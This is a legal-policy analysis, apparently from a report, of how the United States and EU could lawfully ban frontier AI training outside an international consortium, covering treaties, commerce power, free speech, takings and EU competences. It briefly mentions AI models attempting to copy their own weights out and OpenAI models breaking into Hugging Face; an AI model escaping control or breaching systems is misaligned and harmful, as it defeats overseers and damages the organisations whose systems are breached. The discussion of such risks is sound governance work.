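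Gillibrand's bill would require a very senior official to approve the riskiest military uses of AI in writing, after testing and legal review. The department would have to notify the armed services committees of both houses at least 15 days before it first deployed a new category of such systems, though in extraordinary circumstances it could notify them up to 48 hours afterwards. Companies supplying frontier models would have 72 hours to report theft of model weights, including attempts by a model to copy itself out, and seven days to report worrying behaviour such as automated research towards more powerful AI.

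The bill would not reveal a secret training run in time. Its notice rule applies to operational deployment, which the bill defines to exclude testing, training and experiments in a controlled environment. The Defense Department could therefore train a frontier model for months before it had to notify the committees. The bill applies only to that department, so it would not cover the CIA or the Energy Department's laboratories.

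An AI monopoly law could extend the same system to every agency and require notice to Congress before any training run above a tenth of the limit, with no exception for emergencies. A run of that size would take about a month on 1,000 H100s, so even late notice might reach Congress before the run came close to the limit. Few committee members could tell from a classified summary whether a project was harmless, so they would need technical staff with security clearances.

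## What the United States Constitution permits

AI developers would almost certainly sue if Congress banned their frontier training programmes. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so an American court that suspended the ban would undo much of the monopoly. Judges would ask what gave the government the power to impose the ban, and then whether the ban violated anyone's rights.

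### Three ways to join a consortium

The President can make a treaty with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, which means 67 votes if all 100 attend. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention with 74 votes in 1997. Congress can instead pass a statute approving an international agreement, as it did for the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in 1993. That takes a simple majority in each house, although Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate. A union and an industry group later argued that NAFTA needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that whether it did was a political question for the elected branches.

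A President can also make an international agreement alone. This is quick, but the next President can abandon the agreement. Courts have given such agreements legal force within the United States mainly when they settle financial claims with foreign governments. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), for example, the Supreme Court upheld measures carrying out the deal that ended the Iran hostage crisis.

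Congress would have to pass the ban itself in every case, because federal courts have refused since 1812 to punish crimes that Congress has not defined. It would also have to approve any money for the consortium.

### Why a treaty needs a statute

In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that 51 Mexican prisoners were entitled to a review of their convictions because the United States had failed to tell them that they could contact their consulate. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. José Medellín, whom Texas had sentenced to death for murder, asked for his review, and the Texas courts refused. In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Texas by six votes to three.

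The Court accepted that the United States had a duty under international law to comply with the international court's decision. But the UN Charter provides only that each member "undertakes to comply" with such decisions, and the justices read this as a promise that Congress and the President would act later. American courts cannot enforce a treaty of this kind, which lawyers call non-self-executing, until Congress passes a statute to implement it.

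President Bush's instruction could not give the treaties direct effect in domestic law. The Court applied a scale from the 1952 case in which it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills. On that scale, presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. The Court put Bush's instruction in the weakest category because the Senate had ratified the treaties on the understanding that they would have no direct effect at home.

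A clause saying that each member "shall prohibit" training above a limit is the same kind of promise, so the President could not close a data centre under the treaty alone.

### Whether Congress has the power

Congress can legislate only on subjects the Constitution assigns to it. A treaty may extend that list, according to *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Lower courts had struck down a federal law protecting migratory birds because the subject belonged to the states. The United States then signed a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect the birds, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden from enforcing the new law and lost. If the treaty was valid, Justice Holmes wrote, "there can be no dispute about the validity of the statute".

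Carol Anne Bond's case put that rule in some doubt. Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, learned that her husband had made her closest friend pregnant. She went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread toxic chemicals on the woman's car door, mailbox and doorknob, causing one minor burn on a thumb. Federal prosecutors charged her with violating the chemical weapons statute and stealing mail, and she received six years in prison. Bond argued that a treaty could not give Congress power over an ordinary local assault.

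In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices voted to overturn a conviction under the chemical weapons statute. Six avoided the constitutional argument by holding that Congress had not clearly meant the statute to cover purely local crimes. Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito would have decided the case on constitutional grounds, according to Arms Control Law's *Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court* (2014). Alito would limit treaties to matters of legitimate international concern, according to LexPlug's *Bond v. United States*. Training frontier models would easily meet that test, since concern about it would be the reason other governments joined the treaty.

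The offences for possessing model weights are closer to Bond's situation. A court might hesitate to apply a law about an international monopoly to somebody who keeps a stolen model on a server at home, so Congress should state plainly that the offence covers private possession. It should be equally plain about Americans who rent chips abroad, because the Court also noted that federal statutes do not apply outside the country unless Congress clearly says so.

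The ban probably doesn't need a treaty, because Congress can regulate interstate and foreign commerce. The treaty argument mattered in Bond's case only because prosecutors had told the trial court they were not relying on that power. The commerce power is very broad. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court applied a federal wheat quota to an Ohio farmer who fed much of the crop to his own animals. Bryan Caplan, in *LLMs and SCOTUS* (Bet On It), takes the case as evidence that the government has almost unlimited power over the economy, although he thinks free speech should protect language models.

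Congress's power over commerce has limits. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on carrying guns near schools because the offence had nothing to do with commerce. But a developer of frontier models buys chips made in Taiwan and sells access across the world, so a court would almost certainly uphold a ban on training such models. The best precedent for banning possession at home is *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), in which the Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew for themselves, because exempting it would have undermined control of the national market. The statute could also make a connection with interstate commerce part of the offence. Prosecutors could usually prove the connection by showing that the chips had crossed a state line.

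Basing the ban on the commerce power would let Congress pass it before any treaty existed, which is the order Hausenloy and colleagues proposed. The ban would also still have a secure legal basis if the United States later left the treaty.

### Whether training is speech

A treaty would not protect the ban from a free-speech challenge. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court set aside military trials of two women who had killed their husbands on American bases abroad, although agreements with Britain and Japan had allowed the trials. Four justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution's limits.

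American courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. Such a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and few laws pass. A content-neutral law, such as a limit on the volume of concerts, must pass intermediate scrutiny, an easier test that requires an important interest and a reasonable fit. A law that restricts only conduct usually faces neither test.

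Much of the argument for treating AI as speech goes back to Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s. The State Department refused to let him publish the program or his paper about it without an export licence. A district court ruled for Bernstein, and a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit agreed in 1999, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas. *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?* (Rinehart 2024, American Enterprise Institute) cites the case as the benchmark for software as speech. But the appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the rehearing. The opinion is therefore not binding, though it has influenced other judges.

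Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write in readable code and discuss with one another, but not weights. They compare weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, and rely on the Ninth Circuit panel's refusal to treat object code as speech. This overstates the precedent. Rozenshtein points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that the panel explicitly left open whether object code is speech.

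Rozenshtein makes a better argument for the same conclusion. Weights are billions of numbers that even experts cannot read, and people use them to operate a machine. They may convey information about the model, but a padlock also conveys information about how padlocks work, and it is not considered speech. He allows for exceptions, such as a person who publishes weights as a protest against regulation, or users who could not run a model any other way. MIRI's web page for the research, Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, is more tentative than the paper. It mentions only "some degree of protection" for algorithms or outputs, and describes the work as a starting point outside the team's expertise.

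These arguments concern publishing code or weights, whereas a training ban would forbid producing the weights. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, whom Rinehart quotes, sees a "good (though untested) argument" for a right to train a large model on lawfully obtained data. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases a similar claim on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media company's selection of posts as expression. On this analogy, a developer expresses itself when it chooses training data and sets a model's goals.

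A dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department gave courts an opportunity to consider whether training a model is speech. Anthropic would not supply models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the department designated it a "supply chain risk". EFF, a digital rights group, told the court that developing a language model involves many protected choices. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, compared the company to the web designer in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), whom Colorado could not compel to make websites for same-sex weddings. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation because the government seemed to be punishing Anthropic for its public stance, according to Reason's *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'* (2026). Her order therefore does not establish that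 training is speech.

In all of these precedents, the government wanted to change what somebody expressed. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would apply equally to a poetry model and a weather model, so a court would probably call it content-neutral even if it considered training expressive. The developer's best reply might be to cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on a few large newspapers. A language model needs computation roughly as a newspaper needs paper. However, the tax singled out the press, while a FLOP limit would also cover models that don't produce text.

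*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) would give the government a strong recent precedent. Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, where it had about 170 million users. The Supreme Court assumed that the law affected free speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and unanimously upheld it because of the risk that China would collect Americans' data. Since the Court accepted that burden on an existing forum for speech, it would probably accept a limit on making new models, as long as people could still train smaller ones and use the consortium's.

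Rules based on what a model can produce are legally riskier because courts may treat them as rules about content. A test that fails a model for explaining how to make a virus, for example, plainly concerns content. In *Are Government Restrictions on AI Constitutional?* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), computer scientist Jeremy Straub expects courts to strike down many restrictions on AI use for this reason. Salib, a law professor, argues that AI outputs are not protected speech, but warns that if they were, the most effective safety laws would be hard to defend in court.

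Limits on AI development could survive even strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that the government could rely on future harms from AI, and they expect judges to find the risk of biological weapons more persuasive than the risk of humans losing control of AI.

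### Why licensing is safer than a monopoly, and secrecy riskier than both

A law that requires permission before somebody speaks is a prior restraint, which American courts especially distrust. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for AI could be constitutional as an administrative prior restraint if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and review by a judge, and if the government had to justify each refusal. The Supreme Court developed such safeguards for film censorship in the 1960s.

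Safety standards, prompt decisions and judicial review would not help a developer excluded by a monopoly, because it would be refused even if it met every standard. Mark and Scher warn that outright prohibitions on development come close to the kind of prior restraint that courts nearly always reject. Their warning matters only if training counts as speech, but if it does, a monopoly would be harder to defend than the open licensing they had in mind. The government would need evidence that additional developers would be dangerous even under a strict licence, for example because each new frontier laboratory is another place from which model weights can leak.

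Classifying AI research, as the government classifies nuclear weapons designs, would be much harder to defend. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the decisive opinions, the government can block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A court has accepted such an argument about weapons science only once, in 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Another newspaper then published similar information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule.

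In 2025 Mark and Scher thought that the government lacked evidence of danger from AI comparable to its evidence about the hydrogen bomb. It has somewhat more now, since OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but a breach of one company's computers is still much weaker evidence. MIRI's proposed restrictions on research into better algorithms would therefore be among the easiest parts of its plan to challenge on constitutional grounds. The consortium could protect its own secrets more easily. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writings for review, and the consortium's employees could sign similar agreements.

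### If the consortium changes the limit

The closest case on whether an international body can change American law concerns methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries had to stop producing it by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the treaty's members approved at their meetings. In 2004 the members allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for such uses. Of this, 7,659 tonnes could be newly produced, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The members also asked countries to take available stocks into account.

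The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full amount of new production, although American stocks seemed to be at least as large as the year's allowance. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued and lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The judges held that the members' later decisions were not "law" that an American court could enforce. If they were, the judges reasoned, Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international body, or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's consent. These constitutional remarks drew particular attention from international lawyers, according to Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), but the court used them to interpret the Clean Air Act and did not strike anything down.

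If a statute banned training above "the limit set by the consortium", a developer would cite this case as soon as the consortium lowered the limit. Congress could instead incorporate later changes in advance, as the Clean Air Act does by defining the Montreal Protocol to include formal "adjustments" that the treaty's members adopt without a new ratification. The court described this definition but did not need to decide whether it was constitutional, because both sides agreed that the disputed decisions were not adjustments. When the members adjusted the methyl bromide timetable in 1997, Congress passed its own amendment anyway, tied to the treaty schedule as it stood on October 21, 1998.

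The Lacey Act supports a bolder approach. It makes it a crime to trade in wildlife taken in violation of foreign law, and appeals courts have rejected claims that this lets foreign governments write American criminal law. By the same reasoning, Congress could probably exempt anyone with the consortium's written authorisation, as clause 3 of the model offence would. But judges would be more suspicious of a foreign body's power to lower the limit, because that would make more conduct criminal, whereas an exemption only makes punishment less likely.

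Letting an American regulator change the AI limit would be legally safer than letting the consortium do it. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed the Attorney General to ban new drugs temporarily under standards that Congress had set. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it let a federal agency rely on a private body's financial projections because the agency kept the final decision. Congress could set the AI limit at 10^25 FLOP and authorise the regulator to lower it as far as 10^23 after considering the consortium's advice. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, which is MIRI's working estimate, the regulator could offset those gains for a little over four years before reaching 10^23.

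The regulator might refuse to follow the advice, and nobody could easily force it to. The environmental group was able to sue because experts had estimated that two to four of its nearly half a million members would get skin cancer from the extra methyl bromide, but no comparable estimate exists for the harm from a slightly higher training limit.

### Clear authority from Congress

A U.S. Supreme Court ruling of February 2026 makes it much less plausible that a President could start a monopoly under existing emergency laws. President Trump had imposed tariffs on nearly every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a President "regulate" importation during a declared emergency. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Court held by six votes to three that the act does not authorise tariffs.

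Three of the six justices relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for a policy of great economic and political importance. The Court had used it in 2022 to limit the EPA's power over coal-fired electricity and in 2023 to block the cancellation of student loans. These three saw no exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. The other three reached the same result by ordinary interpretation of the statute, so whether the doctrine applies to foreign affairs remains unsettled.

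IEEPA includes a power to "prevent or prohibit" certain transactions, but only when they involve property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and only when the threat comes largely from abroad. An American company training a model in Texas does not easily meet these conditions, even if it has some foreign investors. Rinehart also finds no clear power in the Defense Production Act to stop an American AI system, and notes that amendments to the emergency laws protect communications and information. He concludes that Congress would probably have to legislate.

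The new statute should also give clear authority for the monopoly by stating that only the consortium may carry out reserved training. If Congress merely told a regulator to license frontier training "in the interest of public safety", and the regulator then gave the only licence to the consortium, excluded companies would argue that Congress had never chosen a monopoly, and they would probably win.

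### Compensation for chips, models and closed businesses

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, so it would have to pay for any chips it seized from a law-abiding company for the consortium. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that raisin growers were entitled to compensation when the government claimed part of their crop. Abecassis and colleagues counted 1,079,000 H100-equivalents of American capacity. Buying all of it at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100 would cost about $33 billion.

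A ban on frontier AI development that left the chips with their owners would probably cost the government much less than taking the chips. Kansas banned the manufacture of beer in the 1880s, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) that the state owed a brewer nothing, although his brewery had lost most of its value. Data centre owners would be better off than the brewer, since they could still rent their chips to people who run finished models.

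The companies would also struggle to claim a right to stay in business. In the *Slaughter-House Cases* (1873), the Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana law that gave one company a 25-year monopoly on slaughterhouses around New Orleans. Four of the nine justices dissented, but courts have since become more willing to uphold this kind of economic regulation.

Model weights raise harder questions. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that weights lack the human author that copyright requires, so developers protect them as trade secrets. The Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data that pesticide companies had given to the EPA. A regulation that destroys all of a property's value may automatically count as a taking. Otherwise, courts weigh the loss of value, the owner's reasonable expectations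 when investing, and the character of the government's action.

An order to give existing frontier models to the consortium would therefore probably require payment, perhaps far more than the chips would. Congress could avoid much of this cost by leaving existing models with their owners and banning only new training. It could also forbid the regulator from giving the consortium secrets from licence applications. If a developer is convicted of illegal training, however, the government can confiscate the proceeds of the crime without paying for them.

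A procedure for compensation would also protect the rest of the statute. A federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients and offered them no compensation. In Monsanto's case, the Supreme Court accepted a system that sent companies to arbitration before they could go to court. An AI act should include a similar procedure, so that a dispute about money does not suspend the ban.

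### Vague offences and unwilling states

A criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes involved a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to imagine how such crimes usually happen. A ban on training a model that "could" disempower humanity would require similar speculation from judges, but a ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP would easily survive a vagueness challenge if the act explained how to count the operations.

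Congress also cannot order state officials to enforce a federal ban. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal requirement that local police check the backgrounds of people buying handguns. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it held that Congress could not forbid states to legalise sports betting. California could therefore refuse to inspect data centres or to pass its own training ban, but it could not exempt a company from the federal ban.

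Congress can offer states money for their help, within limits. The Supreme Court let it withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, but in 2012 stopped it from threatening to withhold all of a state's existing Medicaid funding. Hiring federal inspectors would be simpler for AI, since most large clusters are in a limited number of places. The ban can also apply to state universities that own chips, because Congress may regulate states as it regulates private owners. The act should name state universities expressly, for the same reason that it should name federal agencies.

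States have their own AI laws on subjects such as deception and discrimination. Courts have often required a clear statement from Congress before letting a federal agency override state law, according to an essay published by Harvard Law Review. The act should therefore specify which state laws it replaces. It could leave most state AI laws in place because they concern how people use AI.

### The safest design in court

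Of the three legal designs available to a legislature, the general offence with an exemption for the consortium is probably the safest from constitutional challenge, because it applies to training as an activity and no official judges applicants or their models. A licence that only a treaty organisation can obtain is the most exposed, because it resembles the licensing systems that judges know from free-speech cases but gives other applicants no fair chance of approval. A statutory reservation falls in between. It is clear and needs no applications, but naming one privileged developer, partly owned by the government, would help challengers argue that the government wants to control a means of expression.

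Congress should make prohibited training an offence in the same statute that approves the international agreement. It should base the offence on its commerce power as well as the treaty, and keep it separate from restrictions on research. With a severability clause, Congress would ask judges to leave the training ban in force if they struck down another provision, such as the offence of possessing weights.

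The Supreme Court has never decided whether training a model is speech, and this is the largest legal risk to a monopoly. The Court also hasn't decided whether an international body's later decisions can change American criminal law, though Congress can avoid that question by giving the final decision to an American regulator. Whether *Missouri v. Holland* remains good law matters least, since the commerce power would probably be enough to support the legislation without it.

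A developer that challenges an AI law could train models even if it eventually loses, because a court can suspend the law while it considers the case. A nine-month suspension would allow time for two 100-day training runs. Congress shortened this period for the TikTok law by sending challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, and the Supreme Court ruled less than nine months after the law passed. An AI act should also send challenges directly to that court, but with stricter deadlines. It should either take effect only after the first ruling or require that any model trained during a suspension stay sealed until the case ends.

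## Who may legislate in the European Union

Congress could pass an American training ban by itself, but no legislature in the European Union has that much power. A training monopoly there would need both the EU's institutions, which regulate the common market, and the 27 member states, which run the police, the armed forces and the intelligence services.

Few existing European projects would have to stop. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts the EU among the places that hosted no frontier developer in July 2026, because the models of the French company Mistral fell below its cut-off. That cut-off comes from Californian law. A limit of 10^25 FLOP is lower than that cut-off and might well affect Mistral. The larger concern is that a developer shut out of the United States could move to a data centre in Europe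 if no law there stopped it.

### Exclusive, shared and national powers

The EU has only the competences, or legal powers to act on a subject, that its member states have given it by treaty. Under the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), some of these are exclusive (European Union 2016). Only the EU can legislate on customs and foreign trade, for example, unless it authorises member states to act or they are carrying out EU law. Other competences, including the internal market, the environment and criminal justice, are shared. A member state can pass its own laws on these subjects until the EU does, and then loses the power to the extent that the EU has used it. Member states keep power over national security and everything else the treaties don't transfer.

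Under an unusual rule for research in Article 4(3) of the TFEU, the EU can run its own programmes but can't use that power to prevent member states from running theirs. The EU could therefore help pay for a consortium from its research budget, but it would need some other power to stop Germany from financing a rival model.

The most likely legal basis for a ban on private training is Article 114, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to make the internal market work. A law passed under it must actually help trade or competition. In 2000 the European Court of Justice annulled a ban on tobacco advertising, partly because forbidding advertisements on ashtrays and parasols did nothing for trade. Four years later it upheld a ban on selling snus, a tobacco that people place under the lip, because member states were passing different laws about it. A training ban would therefore be safest in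 court if several member states had already set different limits or were about to.

The EU's 2010 directive on animal experiments suggests that Article 114 can cover the training of a model, even if a developer objects that training is research and the article concerns things on sale. The directive rests on Article 114 and requires laboratories to get permission for each project, including basic research that may never lead to a product. The Court would ask whether the ban restricted business and scientific freedom more than necessary, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects both. If Article 114 proved too narrow, Article 352 allows the EU to pursue its objectives without a specific power, but every government must agree.

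### Who could sign a consortium treaty

When the EU legislates on a subject, its member states can lose the power to sign treaties on that subject. In 1970 the member states were negotiating the European Road Transport Agreement (ERTA), which limited the working hours of lorry crews. The EU's predecessor had adopted its own rules on this a year earlier, so the European Commission argued that the member states could no longer negotiate for themselves. In 1971 the Court of Justice agreed in principle that once common rules exist, member states may not accept international obligations that affect those rules, whether they act alone or together. The Commission still lost the case, because the talks had begun years before the rules were adopted.

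Under the ERTA principle, now in Article 3(2) of the TFEU, only the EU may conclude an international agreement where doing so "may affect common rules or alter their scope". Article 216 makes the EU's agreements binding on its member states. If the EU set a training limit, France could no longer promise the United States a different one.

Any promise not to export chips to countries outside the treaty would also have to come from the EU, because trade policy is an exclusive EU competence under Article 207. The Court held in 1995 that trade policy includes export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, even when the controls are imposed for security reasons.

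Article 218 sets the procedure for the EU to join a treaty. The Council of the European Union, in which national ministers vote, authorises the negotiations and later approves the result. Approval usually requires the votes of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. The European Parliament must also consent if the treaty creates new institutions, as a consortium treaty would. A government can ask the Court beforehand whether the treaty is compatible with EU law. If the Court finds it incompatible, the EU can't join unless the treaty is amended or the EU's founding treaties are.

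A consortium treaty would cover both EU and national powers:

| What the treaty would require | Main source of power | Who would have to agree within the EU |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on private training | Article 114, shared | A qualified majority in the Council, and the European Parliament |
| Controls on chip exports | Article 207, exclusive | A qualified majority in the Council, and the European Parliament |
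| Prison sentences | Article 83, shared | The Council and the European Parliament, then each national legislature |
| Money from national budgets | National | Each member state that pays |
| Limits on armed forces and intelligence services | National | Each member state |

A mixed agreement is a treaty that both the EU and its member states join. The way a treaty is financed can be enough to require one. In 1979, the Court decided that the member states would have to take part in a planned international agreement on natural rubber if they financed its rubber stockpile directly.

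Each member state ratifies a mixed agreement under its own constitution, which can take many years. The EU, its member states and Canada signed a trade agreement in October 2016, and ten member states had still not ratified it in 2025. Most of it has applied provisionally since 2017, but provisional application normally covers only the parts within the EU's own powers. A consortium could start work under provisional application, but without any binding promise from the intelligence services.

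### How the EU joined the Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the closest recent example of how the EU joins an AI treaty. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries and is separate from the EU. The EU signed the convention in September 2024, and the European Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The ministers approved it on April 21, and the EU ratified it on May 15 (Council of Europe, 2026), about 20 months after signing.

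*Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (Council of the European Union, 2026) states that the EU has exclusive competence under Article 3(2) because the convention overlaps so much with the EU's existing AI rules. Only the EU would therefore join, with no separate ratification by member states, and it would carry out the convention through laws it already had.

The EU could do this because the convention leaves out the most sensitive subjects. Its members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. A consortium treaty would have to cover both. The ministers also told the Commission not to discuss national security at the convention's meetings. They wrote that the division of powers for any future AI agreement would depend on its content, so they did not concede that the EU could join a consortium alone.

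The EU wants 27 votes at the convention's meetings, one for each member state. If it cannot get them, the ministers want the Commission to propose that the member states join as well. Other members of a consortium would probably resist a similar demand, since it would give the EU 27 votes and the United States and China one each.

### Why the AI Act is not a training ban

The EU's 2024 AI Act already applies directly in every member state, but it mainly regulates how companies sell and use AI. According to AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. It also excludes models built solely for scientific research and systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company could therefore train a model of any size in Paris without breaking the Act, as long as nobody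 had begun to use it.

The Act sets a reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute. A company that intends to sell a model this large in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This information would be useful to a national authority, but the company does not need permission for the training run.

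A developer that keeps a finished model for its own use may still fall under the Act. Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that using a model inside the company can count as putting it into service, and that the exemption for scientific research is narrow. He compares this exemption with the EU's chemicals law, which treats work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year as scientific research, but does not treat pilot plant trials that way. By that standard, a company that used an unreleased frontier model to build its next product would not be exempt. The Commission takes a similar view of models used internally for processes essential to a service for customers. Neither interpretation would make it illegal to train the model.

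Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but left this gap open. In the article on scope, the new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changes only the provisions on product safety and data protection. The exclusions for research, defence and national security are unchanged.

From December 2, 2026, the amendments ban the marketing and use of AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and of those that make child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states in its recitals that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. The EU has thus outlawed certain AI products but has deliberately not restricted their development.

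The new enforcement powers would be more useful for a monopoly. The AI Office, part of the Commission, now directly supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Its inspectors can enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms, with help from national police if the company resists. If national law requires a judge's approval, the judge may check that the use of force is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not decide whether the inspection is necessary. Companies that refuse to cooperate can face daily penalties.

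The EU could give the AI Office the same powers over training runs and large data centres. A separate regulation would be simpler than rewriting the AI Act, whose exclusions for research protect thousands of laboratories that have nothing to do with frontier models.

### What national security covers

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, one of the EU's two main treaties, national security remains "the sole responsibility of each Member State". Governments have often argued that this puts everything their security services do outside EU law, but the Court of Justice has repeatedly rejected that argument.

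In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), France argued that it could make telecommunications companies store their customers' data because it needed the data for national security. The Court held that EU law applied because the duty fell on private companies. A state acts outside EU law only when its own agencies do the work without imposing duties on businesses. The Court still allowed France to require general storage for a limited time when it faces a serious threat. In 2021 the Court also held that EU rules on working hours can protect soldiers on routine guard duty, though not during military operations.

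The AI Act conflicts with this case law because it exempts national security work "regardless of the type of entity" that carries it out. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that the Court's rulings on the treaties should prevail, since the treaties rank above the Act. The Court has not yet had to decide the question.

Suppose the EU has banned everyone except the consortium from training models with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a member state's intelligence service begins a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. On 4,000 H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed, the run would take about 146 days.

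If a member state's intelligence service carried out a banned training run with its own staff and chips, the EU could probably do very little. Even if the ban expressly covered intelligence services, the government would have a strong case that the EU had no power to include them. The Commission might never learn of the run, because Article 346 of the TFEU lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure harmful to its essential security interests. If the state had itself signed the consortium treaty, it would be in breach, and its own courts could act if national law bound the service. If only the EU had signed, the other consortium members could blame the EU, which would have no power to stop the run.

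The answer might change if the service hired a private company that rented chips from a cloud provider. Both are businesses in the internal market, so the Court could apply its reasoning in *La Quadrature du Net* and rule that the ban covered them. The government could still claim an exception for national security, but it would have to show that the exception was necessary. That would be hard if the consortium had offered to adapt one of its own models for the service. If the service later gave its model to the ordinary police, the AI Act would apply to that use, because the purpose would no longer be exclusively national security.

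Another member state that discovered the run would also have to be careful about where it complained, because only the EU's Court of Justice may settle disputes between member states about EU rules. Ireland took the United Kingdom, then a member state, to an international tribunal over pollution from the Sellafield nuclear site. The Court ruled in 2006 that Ireland had broken EU law by doing so, since much of the dispute concerned EU rules. A consortium treaty with its own tribunal would need to specify which disputes between EU members the tribunal could hear.

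The safest arrangement would be for every member state to sign the treaty and pass a national law that expressly binds its armed forces and intelligence services. The EU could then regulate companies without having to prove that it also has power over intelligence services.

### Offences across the EU

The EU can't send anyone to prison itself, but under Article 83 of the TFEU it can set minimum rules on offences and penalties in a directive, a law that specifies what member states' own laws must achieve. National parliaments then write the offences, and national prosecutors bring the cases.

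The EU can set minimum rules on offences and penalties for the serious cross-border crimes listed in Article 83(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which include terrorism, arms trafficking and computer crime. Training a model on one's own chips does not fit any of them well. The Council can add a crime to the list if every government agrees and the European Parliament consents. It first did so in November 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when it added violations of EU sanctions. Until then, some member states had treated these violations as minor administrative matters.

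The directive on sanctions violations followed in April 2024. For the more serious offences, member states must set a maximum prison sentence of at least five years and a maximum fine for companies of at least 5% of worldwide turnover or €40 million. National laws can be harsher. Trading in military or dual-use goods can be a crime even if the trader was only seriously negligent, which would be a useful model for laws covering companies that sell AI chips without checking the buyer.

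The sanctions directive also shows how slow this route is. The Commission proposed adding the crime in May 2022, and member states had until May 2025 to pass national laws. At the rate of algorithmic progress that MIRI assumes, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP to train at the start of that period would need less than 4 × 10^23 by the end.

Article 83(2) would suit a training ban better than Article 83(1). It lets the EU require criminal penalties when they are essential to enforce rules the EU has already harmonised, and normally needs only a qualified majority. The EU used it in 2014 to make member states punish insider dealing. The EU could set the training limit under Article 114 and pass a directive on offences at the same time, without first adding a new crime to the list in Article 83(1).

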